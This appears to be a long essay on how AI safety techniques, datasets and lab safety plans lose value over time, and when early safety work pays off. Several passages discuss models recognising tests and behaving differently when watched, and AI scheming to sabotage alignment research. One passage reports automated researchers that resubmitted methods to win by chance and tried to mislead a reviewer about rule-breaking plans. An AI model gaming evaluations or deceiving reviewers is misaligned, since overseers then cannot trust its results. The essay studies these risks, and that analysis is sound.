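*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. On its scale, 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best. Scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google. Anthropic's increase may partly reflect model size, since the lower score came from a small model and the higher score from a large one.

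Keeping the questions secret does not prevent this, because a model can recognise a test it has never seen. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that some recognition may be unavoidable. Many of the dangers it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that developers probably do not yet give to models, so a well-informed model has good reason to suspect a test.

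Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model misbehaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found little change in reasoning models' behaviour when their output stated that they were being tested.

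A model's answers are also a poor measure of whether it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could tell tests from ordinary conversations using the internal activity of each of the six open models they studied. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign that it had noticed. By contrast, an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

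Tools for measuring recognition also age. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen to reveal one model's awareness could work poorly on another, lowering its score by up to 0.08, so they choose new questions for each model. Similarly, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) matched each alignment failure they studied in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* to a particular target model.

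### Renewing data and keeping the recipe

Akhtar and colleagues recommend regularly adding new questions, which addresses both saturation and leaks. They found that larger tests saturated less, because more questions make it easier to distinguish models of similar ability. Tests written by experts also seemed to last longer. Keeping tests private made no clear difference, although only four of the 60 tests were private. Expert design also offers limited protection. The study lists ARC-AGI among the tests that had resisted saturation, but scores on its third version have since risen from under 1% to at least 70% in eight months.

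Renewing preference data has long been routine. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic had people compare answers from its best current model, then added the new comparisons to the old ones. Later methods require less judging. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes generating a single batch of the new model's answers before training and mixing it with existing data, which avoids constant judging. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts an old reward model using a newer model's answers, without anyone judging them.

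Alignment datasets and safety tests are easier to update if the original team keeps the recipe as well as the data. The recipe includes the instructions to annotators, the code that generates examples and the rules for scoring them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) uses 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Researchers can collect new comparisons the same way whenever new models appear. Recipes can become obsolete too, but usually later than the data they produce. Instructions for comparing two chat replies will work for the next chatbot, but may not suit an agent that works unsupervised for a week.

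Suppose a safety dataset takes 2,000 hours of expert work. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid human researchers, it costs $300,000. If renewing it each year costs 40% of that, a team would spend $120,000 a year. The team could instead spend $60,000 on a small trial version and $15,000 a year on keeping the process for making the dataset in working order, then make the full dataset when someone needs it. Apart from the hourly rate, these figures are illustrative, and they ignore interest and changes in prices.

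| Lead time | Make it once, at the end | Make it now and renew it every year | Keep the recipe and make it at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $300,000 | $420,000 | $375,000 |
| 12 years | $300,000 | $1,740,000 | $540,000 |
| 24 years | $300,000 | $3,180,000 | $720,000 |

With a lead time of 12 years, renewing a dataset every year costs nearly six times as much as making it once. Renewal is worthwhile only if having a current dataset during those 12 years is worth at least $120,000 a year. A dataset that has no use until transformative AI arrives doesn't meet that threshold, but a test for deception easily could, because developers need to test the models they release now.

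Making the dataset once is cheapest, but only if the team knows when to start. If dangerous systems arrive sooner than expected, the team may have neither a dataset nor a tested way to make one. In the 12-year case, keeping the recipe costs an extra $20,000 a year, and the team would then need only enough time to run it.

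## How written safety plans age

A written safety plan can go out of date even if AI methods stay the same, because it also depends on an organisation to carry it out and, often, on governments to cooperate. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from April 2025, is a good plan to check because it states its assumptions and what would follow if they were wrong.

### What Google DeepMind's plan depends on

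The plan rests on five assumptions, and each affects what the researchers chose to work on.

| Assumption | What the researchers do because of it |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep building leading systems by current methods | Choose safeguards that fit the current way of training models |
| AI will not stop improving when it matches the most capable people | Use AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems |
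| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but it could be by 2030 | Prefer safeguards that developers can put in place quickly |
| AI that automates research may speed up its own development | Expect AI to take on more of the safety work |
| Capabilities will not jump unless computing power or research effort does | Test the plan as models improve, and leave much more powerful systems for later |

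Because powerful AI might arrive by 2030, the researchers wanted an "anytime" approach, which a developer could put into practice at short notice. Other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. The researchers still recommend some investment in slower work, such as agent foundations and formal methods. An anytime approach is more likely to be ready in time, but it makes the plan depend more on today's methods.

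They give three reasons to expect those methods to last: any rival would start far behind in expertise and investment, developers have little incentive to look for one while the current methods keep improving, and no mature alternative looks as promising.

The researchers also describe what would happen if they were wrong. If progress stalled, much of their research would become less relevant, but so would the dangers it addresses, so the plan would "fail relatively gracefully". If developers switched to different methods, the dangers would remain, but many of the plans would "no longer be appropriate".

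### Which risks the plan postpones

For most technologies, the researchers would rather release a product in stages and fix problems as they appear, because safeguards designed too early may turn out to be unworkable or unnecessary. But harms that would seriously damage humanity have to be prevented before anyone observes them. During the Manhattan Project, for example, physicists had to use theory alone to rule out the possibility that a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere.

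The researchers compromise by acting now on risks from capabilities they can foresee and postponing work on the rest until there is evidence about the capabilities involved. That evidence may show that a worry was unfounded or how to design a safeguard. This approach works only if people foresee a risk before it arises and safety research speeds up along with the rest of AI research.

One of the postponed risks is goal drift, in which a model's goals change because of what it learns or works out while in use. A model trained to keep patients well might reason its way to a new idea of what "well" means, and its safety training might then no longer apply. The researchers thought that models in early 2025 learned far too little from context for this to happen, citing ARC-AGI, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. They also argued that transformers give up much of their capacity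 for sequential reasoning in exchange for fast training, so goal drift might require a new architecture.

Both reasons are weaker in late 2026. Leading models now score at least 70% on the third version of ARC-AGI. They can do long sequential reasoning by writing it out, and Astra's reported looping may let it do more of this reasoning without written steps. But a high ARC-AGI score shows only that a model can learn an unfamiliar task, and its goals may stay the same as it learns. The researchers wanted people to keep monitoring this ability to notice when goal drift became more plausible. By that standard, it is time to study the risk directly.

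The researchers' plan addresses part of the risk from recursive improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and postpones the rest. They expected AI to do much the same kinds of research as people, and the plan covers a misaligned model that sabotages this work. It postpones the risks from AI that edits its own weights, which they did not expect in the foreseeable future. It also leaves open how to respond if AI speeds up capabilities research much more than safety research.

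Nineteen months later, Fan's team had an open model edit its own weights to correct a narrow fault in its mathematics. This is much less than redesigning itself, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* still places AI that builds and trains its own successors in the future, without giving a date.

### What METR found at Anthropic

AI's contribution to ordinary research has grown much faster. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's pace on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

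These figures are estimates. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

If AI is doubling the pace of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers' own work by far more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power stays on its old path, then

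speed-up in labour = (speed-up in methods)²,

which gives a range of four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because each further improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Google DeepMind's researchers had called this kind of acceleration plausible, so METR's finding supports one of their assumptions. They also expected AI to speed up safety research about as much as capabilities research, since both involve running experiments and making datasets. METR's estimate concerns capabilities, so it doesn't show whether safety research speeds up as much.

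METR's findings are less encouraging for the rule of waiting for evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review 16 weeks after that date. If progress were twice as fast as before, those 16 weeks would contain about 32 weeks of progress at the old pace. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so the evidence may also become less clear.

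People outside the company have even less warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise no change of pace. The steady acceleration is visible only when Anthropic's internal models are included. So capabilities may improve smoothly, as Google DeepMind's researchers assumed, and still seem to jump to anyone who sees only released models.

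Acceleration also shortens how long the plan's evidence holds. The researchers looked at whether computing power, data and better algorithms could keep driving progress for five years, to 2030. If progress kept its old pace from April to October 2025 and has been twice as fast since, the remaining four and a half years of progress would take two and a quarter years and be complete by about January 2028. If it has been 1.4 times as fast, the date would be about December 2028. These dates are illustrative, because they apply an estimate for one company to the whole field.

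Faster research may also make it easier to replace today's methods. The researchers argued, in part, that any rival approach would lack expertise. But if AI can supply much of the labour, a small group with a promising alternative could catch up sooner. The plan assumes both that AI will speed up research and that current methods will last, but the more AI speeds up research, the less safe the second assumption becomes.

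### OpenAI's four-year plan

Some plans fail before anyone finds out whether their technical ideas were right. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. A new team would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

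OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to the 20% of computing power it was promised, according to six people familiar with its work who spoke to Fortune (2024). It got a much smaller amount from the regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. One of them said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it.

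The idea of automating alignment research has lasted better than the OpenAI team that proposed it. AI now does a substantial part of the research at Anthropic, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner have used automated researchers to correct some well-understood alignment failures. OpenAI noted in 2023 that its methods might fail if models learned to detect and undermine supervision during training. The assumption that they won't looks less secure now that newer models have become better at recognising tests.

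### Nine versions of Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy two months after OpenAI announced its team. The policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic (2026) lists the revisions to the policy.

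| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | More flexibility, including six months between rounds of tests instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A new weapons threshold, and two separate thresholds for automated AI research |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers some threats from insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
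| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer definition of doubling the rate of AI progress |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power for the company's oversight trust to arrange outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for chemical and biological weapons |

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now lists version 3.4, from July 2026, which brings the total to eight revisions in less than three years, or about one every four months. Most were small, and the policy wasn't rewritten until after 29 months, so it became obsolete more slowly than the count suggests.

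Version 3.0 set a threshold for AI that compressed two years of progress into one. Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified doubling overall progress in capabilities. Cotra estimates that overall progress doubles only when researchers are about ten times as productive, so the first reading would have set a far lower threshold. Even with the clearer wording, Cotra judged in early November 2026 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, while the company was still saying that it might do so imminently. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

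Explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons why the old policy no longer worked:

- Measurement. Models came close to the thresholds without clearly crossing them. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not prove it was high. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished.
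- Politics. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer. Instead, they gave priority to competitiveness and economic growth.
- Cooperation. The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting models from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

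When Anthropic wrote the policy, language models were essentially chat interfaces. They can now use computers and carry out long tasks, but this change is not one of the company's main reasons for rewriting the policy.

Anthropic had postponed part of its plan, much as Google DeepMind did later. It described safeguards in detail for the next level of capability but left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about them. It put the detailed safeguards into effect in May 2025, 20 months after publishing the policy. Postponing the higher levels would help only if the conditions for defining them improved. Anthropic was counting on clearer evidence and more help from governments, but by 2026 it had neither.

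### A law written before general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act is a clearer case of an outdated technical premise. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI systems mainly by their intended use, such as screening job applicants. That approach doesn't fit a language model that can screen applicants, write software and answer medical questions. The proposal was outdated before it became law, but the slow negotiations gave legislators time to add rules for general-purpose models, which have their own chapter in the final Act of 2024.

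### How different the world could be in nine years

Ord's essay for Forethought argues that plans for a distant future have to allow for institutional change as well as new technology. If transformative AI arrived in 2028, the United States would probably have the same president as in 2026, and the main AI companies and technologies would be familiar. If it arrived in 2035, much of that could have changed. A financial crash might have ruined today's leading companies. Export controls might have pushed China to build a strong chip industry, or an invasion of Taiwan might have cut off the West's largest chip supplier. High unemployment might have made voters far more willing to regulate AI. People who had warned about AI for years might have lost credibility because nothing transformative had happened yet.

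Ord gives no probabilities for these events, but his argument holds even if only a few of them happen. The nine years before the essay included a pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the growing isolation of the United States, so it is reasonable to expect a similar amount of change by 2035.

The plans from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that nine years may be an overestimate. OpenAI's plan lost its team in ten months, and the political expectations in Anthropic's plan had failed within 29 months. Two plans from fast-growing companies can't establish a typical rate, but in both cases the institutions changed before the technical ideas failed.

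Google DeepMind's researchers avoided some of this risk by leaving governance out of their plan, though they consider it at least as important as the technical work. Parts of the plan still rely on institutions. To prevent misuse, they propose that developers block access to dangerous capabilities, which assumes that those capabilities come from leading models built by a few central developers. If people could get the same capabilities by combining several easily copied components, blocking access to one of them would not help.

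### What an outdated plan leaves behind

A plan can still be worth writing if the work it prompts outlasts it. Anthropic says its 2023 policy led it to build better classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and it has kept improving them since the rewrite. This is Anthropic's judgement of its own policy, and it might have built the classifiers anyway, because they were fairly obviously useful against misuse. But Google DeepMind's safety team also credits its own framework with getting defences ready before Google needed them. At both companies, the benefit came from requirements specific enough for engineers to start work.

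A plan can also help its makers by explaining why it leaves things out. Google DeepMind's researchers gave their reasons for postponing work on goal drift, so readers can tell that higher ARC-AGI scores are a reason to reconsider. Without those reasons, nobody would know which evidence should change the decision.

Outsiders may gain less, because they depend on the commitments and not on the skills or tools a company develops along the way. Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it sets out many detailed goals as nonbinding public targets. Anthropic says it remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it. A government or competitor deciding how far to rely on Anthropic's restraint gets much less reassurance from that than from the 2023 commitment.

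The policy's influence on other institutions may last longer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. A company can rewrite its own policy at any time, but these laws still require it to have one.

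## What an early start gains and the case for waiting

Techniques, datasets and plans lose value as they age, but some early work becomes more valuable with time. In 2014 Toby Ord weighed these effects against each other to work out how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it. His essay for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, covers all risks to humanity's survival or long-term future, with AI as its main example.

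### Ord's five effects

One effect that favours waiting is what Ord called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to deal with it. Suppose someone spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. They might then learn that another risk was more serious, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have helped more. In each case the work would have lost value even if the technique still worked.

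The other four effects favour an early start:

- Course setting. If a movement is training specialists when it will need generalists, correcting the mistake saves more the sooner it happens.
- Self-improvement. A university degree is worth more at the start of a career, because there are more years left to use it. An organisation benefits in the same way from becoming more efficient or less likely to collapse.
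- Growth. Money invested at a few per cent a year above inflation buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting people to a cause can grow faster than that, until most of those who are likely to be interested have joined. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work.
- Serial depth. Some work has stages that must follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so extra people at the end cannot make up for a late start.

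Ord then roughly estimated the size of these effects. Research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as the same research done later, while an hour spent on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much. If both figures were right, the hour spent on growth or course setting would be worth at least a hundred times the hour of research. Ord called the figures "quite plausible" but gave no data for them. He was least sure about serial depth. Examples from business suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, and he could not say how the benefit compared with the risk of working on the wrong problem.

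Ord advised concentrating on course setting, self-improvement and growth for about a decade and leaving most research on specific risks for later. Money and political influence would keep their value well, because people could redirect them to whatever turned out to matter. He allowed that some technical research should come early, to check whether a risk was credible, attract academics or give a young movement something concrete to show donors. But he valued such research more for its effect on growth and course setting than for its findings.

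The Future of Humanity Institute's *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a report from the same project, puts more weight on uncertainty about when AI will arrive. If AI arrives soon, there will be no time left for postponed work. If it arrives late, many more people will probably be working on the problem by then, so each extra hour will add less. The report concludes that early work is better, other things being equal, and that the possibility of early AI, though unlikely, may be neglected. Ord's advice is vulnerable to this objection because it depends on having decades available.

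### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson thought that even Ord's kind of early work was premature. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that people would later know more about AI and have more resources to spend on it. He repeated the point about resources in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), arguing that money invested now, instead of spent on analysis, would pay for far more analysis later.

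Hanson also argued that useful safety work needs a concrete system. Engineers studying hypothetical accidents at a nuclear plant start from a particular design and ask what would happen if a certain pipe burst or strut broke. He saw little value in doing the same for an abstract description of a future machine.

He also opposed building up a research field far in advance, which he compared to asking people in the year 1000 to start a field to study nuclear war. He thought some people should always be thinking about a distant problem, if only to notice when the time has come to work on it, but that a hundred would probably be enough and ten might do. He worried that a larger movement would raise so many false alarms that nobody would believe a real one.

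The comparison with the year 1000 is persuasive because the lead time is a thousand years, but it is weak evidence about a lead time of ten or twenty. Hanson told his interviewers he had no objection to research that assumed advanced AI would resemble current neural networks, if broadly human-level AI was likely to come from those techniques within 20 years. He thought that unlikely because he expected human-level AI to take at least another century. That forecast now looks much too long. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which is cautious by 2026 standards, gave an 80% chance that AI would outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation before 2100. By Hanson's own test, the case for waiting is much weaker than it was in 2019.

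His point about concrete systems has held up better. Preference learning, which researchers tested on working agents from the start, has lasted much better than agent foundations, which was the furthest from any real system. But starting with concrete systems doesn't guarantee that research will last, since research on safe interruptibility also began with algorithms people were using.

### How much warning a problem gives

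Many people who favour early work reply that some problems become visible too late to solve. Hanson answers that this depends on a sudden takeoff, in which one AI system quickly surpasses all the others.

Hanson explained the connection with a calculation. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, there is a 1 in 200 chance it will arrive next year, which is high enough to justify preparing now. If it depends on many small advances, it may take 10% more or less time than expected, but it will not arrive next year. Hanson thinks innovation usually works in the second way. Locomotives, for example, improved through many small steps and only a few larger ones. He was therefore puzzled that so many experts rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff but still treated AI risk as urgent.

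Wei Dai, who has long written about AI alignment, gave several reasons not to wait in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. Making an AI safe adds to the cost of designing and running it, so if unsafe systems come first, safe ones may never catch up. AI could also take over the economy at a pace that is slow by AI standards but leaves people little time to respond. Dai added in the discussion that the safest approaches might depend on solving philosophical problems that could take a century, so even a clear ten-year warning would then come far too late.

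Hanson replied that solving a problem depends mostly on total resources, not time, so people could save now and spend heavily once they saw signs of trouble. He also doubted that philosophical work would help much before anyone had seen the systems. Dai objected that money was not the main shortage. A funder can invest money and have more later, but keeping a researcher off alignment for ten years does not produce more researchers. If Dai is right, saving money is a poor substitute for training researchers early.

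Their dispute is largely about serial depth, the effect Ord was least sure of. One participant in the discussion compared alignment to general relativity, which fifty Einsteins would not have discovered fifty times as fast. Another guessed that in software development

output = time × log(number of programmers).

By this formula, ten people working for ten years produce five times as much as a hundred people working for one year, though both groups put in 100 person-years. A third participant pointed out that this doesn't hold if the solution is a single breakthrough that a small team could make. In that case, ten times as many independent teams have almost ten times the chance of finding it, provided that each team's chance is small. None of this is based on measurements of alignment research.

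The decline of chain-of-thought monitoring is some evidence that a problem can develop faster than the response to it, even when progress is gradual and the warning is public. There was no sudden takeoff, and researchers had warned of the decline fourteen months earlier, yet nobody had a good substitute ready. But the case supports Hanson on another point, since nobody could have done much about this problem in 2014, before models that reasoned at length in words existed. The evidence favours starting as soon as a specific problem can be identified, which may be years before it causes harm but decades after people first worry about AI.

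### Ord's advice in hindsight

Ord based his schedule on a survey of 174 experts. Their median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers, which suggested that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. Ord's own median for transformative AI is now 2038, and *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, summarises his view as "likely a decade away". If he is right, the period he was planning for was only slightly shorter than he assumed, but on the AI Futures Project's view it was about 13 years.

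As a rough calculation, suppose direct research done in 2014 falls to a tenth of its value over 30 years, while work on growth rises to ten times its value, both at steady rates. After t years, the research is worth 10^(−t/30) times as much as equivalent research done then, and the work on growth is worth 10^(t/30) times as much.

| Arrival of transformative AI | Years after 2014 | Value of early research | Value of early growth | Advantage of growth |
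|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2044, the middle of Ord's range | 30 | 0.10 | 10 | 100 times |
| 2038 | 24 | 0.16 | 6.3 | 40 times |
| 2027 | 13 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 7 times |

These numbers are illustrative, since Ord did not propose steady rates. He expected movements to grow fast at first and then level off, so the last row may understate the value of early growth. Research in this table loses value at about 8% a year, close to the 9% from the rough scores for eight lines of safety research. The agreement is partly luck, because Ord's figure also covers work on the wrong risk and work that others would have done anyway.

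With a shorter period, growth keeps its advantage, but the time to switch to direct research comes much sooner. Ord wanted to spend about the first ten of 30 years mainly on growth. The first third of a 24-year period would have ended in 2022, and the first third of a 13-year period in 2018. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, his reasoning would have supported switching to technical work at about the time the first preference-learning papers appeared. A movement that followed the original schedule would have switched around 2024, with three years left.

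Whether the direct research of 2014 to 2020 repaid its cost is harder to say, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Only one of the eight lines, preference learning, reached leading products. If all eight cost the same and the other seven were worth nothing, preference learning had to be worth eight times its own cost for the whole set to break even. It may well have been, given how widely developers use it. But it also made chatbots more useful, so AI companies had their own reasons to develop it, perhaps only a little later. Ord described this part of nearsightedness as work "going to get done anyway". The period's greatest technical success is therefore weak evidence for what early safety research added.

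The case for early growth has better-known successes, though the founders are usually the ones who describe them. In his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments seek their advice. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It has more than 10,000 members, and he estimates that it has done thousands of times as much good as he could have done alone. Organisations that failed to grow rarely appear in such essays, so these cases show that very large gains are possible but not how often they happen.

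In 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum featured the Global Priorities Project essay again and asked readers whether their movement should have put more into funding, influence and general expertise. One reader replied that the movement still had less talent and power than large problems require, and that people had several times abandoned work that was helping it grow.

Ord now gives a reason for early direct work that was missing in 2014: fewer people are working on AI safety and governance than will be later, so each person's contribution counts for more. He still defends slow projects, such as writing a book. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the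 best about half the time after accounting for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

### Work that AI can redo cheaply

Ord mentioned in passing that later researchers might do the same work more easily with better tools. In 2026 those tools include AI systems that do research, and they create a kind of depreciation that needs no change of AI methods. Suppose a team spends $100,000 on a safety technique in 2026 and it still works perfectly in 2031. If an automated researcher could by then develop an equally good one for $5,000, having the old one saves only $5,000. The surviving share is 5%, and the depreciation rate is

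δ = ln(20) / 5 ≈ 0.60,

or 60% a year. The figures are illustrative, but they show how falling costs could matter far more than the obsolescence of the technique itself. The calculation leaves out any use of the technique before 2031. It also assumes that people have time to redo the work, because in an emergency the finished technique could be worth its full original value.

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested how well AI can already do such work. They chose ten known alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and vulnerability to jailbreaks. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The copies read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared the results. Training with each method was limited to about 30 minutes on one graphics chip.

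The automated researchers tried to improve several safety tests at once. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The researchers then took the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards improvement on every test. A method that closes 40% of the gap on one test and 10% on another scores √(0.4 × 0.1) = 20%, but a method that fails to improve one of them scores zero. The rules disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, whatever their safety score.

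For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test that the automated researchers had never seen. The selected methods kept their benefits on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had already published a paper on the subject and had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the automated researchers took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Starting them from a human idea did not improve their results.

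The people were at a serious disadvantage because they could not test and revise their ideas. The automated team tried about 150 methods for each failure, and picking the best of that many noisy scores exaggerates its success. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct contest, and it is better evidence about cost. An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour, so five of them working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, excluding the graphics chips and the work of building the system. At $150 an hour, the human ideas cost up to about $5,100 for each failure.

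This strengthens Hanson's argument about resources. Someone who spent $150 on an hour of safety research in 2017 could instead have invested the money. If it had earned, say, 5% a year above inflation, it would have grown to about $233 by 2026, enough for 58 hours of an automated researcher's time. The comparison holds only for research that AI can do well, and few people in 2017 could have known which research that would be.

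In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours making training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Training on only about 2,400 examples raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released after full alignment training. Both scores cover only the ten failures in the study.

The automated researchers still relied on earlier work. People had built the tests, and improving a single test did not produce methods that worked more widely. When Chen and colleagues removed the review of earlier research from one run on sycophancy, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Almost all the methods for sycophancy built on a technique from 2023. So a specific fix may lose most of its value when AI can produce another, while a good test or a published idea becomes an input to much more research.

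### What automated researchers may not replace

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that people should try very hard to automate this research but gives several ways it could fail, including that nobody may be able to tell whether the results are good. Research is easiest to judge when success means improving a number, as in the August study. Experimental science is harder to judge, but scientists have a good record of settling disputes with new evidence. Conceptual research, such as deciding which future dangers deserve attention, often relies on people thinking and arguing, and they may never agree.

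AI systems might also scheme, deliberately working against their developers to gain power. They could sabotage alignment research or pretend to be unable to do it. Chen and colleagues found nothing that serious, but 39 of the 1,601 methods involved cheating. In 26 cases the automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. These systems were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about systems that would.

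Even honest and capable systems might lack what they need to do alignment research well. Carlsmith notes that alignment, as a young field, has few examples of excellent work to learn from and few experts to give feedback. Developers might not spend enough on the research, or leave enough time for it while AI capabilities improve quickly. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suspects a more basic disadvantage. Companies can judge capabilities by objective results such as revenue and can usually recover from mistakes, whereas alignment depends on fallible human judgement and a failure may be permanent. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that people already miss errors in models' output, and that early successes could make them complacent.

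Slow experiments would limit automated researchers too. In the August study, each automated researcher made roughly 30 attempts within two days. But Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when an AI agent works for days at a time. If each attempt took five days, 30 in a row would take 150 days, however cheap the labour.

Carlsmith still thinks automation is the best route, partly because AI could run many experiments on how to check research that people find hard to judge. He suggests aiming first for AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, which should be easier than aligning a superintelligence. People would then need their preparation sooner, so it would lose less value with age. At the rough loss rate of 9% a year, a method for checking automated research would keep 84% of its value after two years but only 34% after twelve.

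## Calculating the best lead time

Early work has more time to produce results but also loses more value before anyone needs it, so most kinds of work have a best time to start. A small model shows how to find it. Its inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how fast extra time improves a safety technique, and the depreciation rates are mostly guesses. The model still shows which inputs matter and how much.

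### A model of one piece of work

Suppose a team produces the first version of a technique s years before people need it. During those years, others test it, repair it and adopt it, so it reaches a share 1 − e^(−ks) of the benefit it would have had with unlimited time. The constant k is how fast extra time pays off. At k = 0.5, the technique reaches 39% of its potential after one year, 63% after two and 92% after five. Over the same period it depreciates at the rate δ, so its value when people need it is

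V(s) = (1 − e^(−ks)) · e^(−δs).

The first factor has a precedent in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models companies racing to build advanced AI. In that model, the chance that the AI is aligned starts near zero and rises toward certainty at a diminishing rate as research time increases.

The best lead time is the point at which a little more time would add as much through improvement as it takes away through ageing. Setting the slope of V to zero gives

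k · e^(−ks) = δ · (1 − e^(−ks)),

and solving for s gives

s* = ln(1 + k/δ) / k.

The table shows the result in years for three values of each constant.

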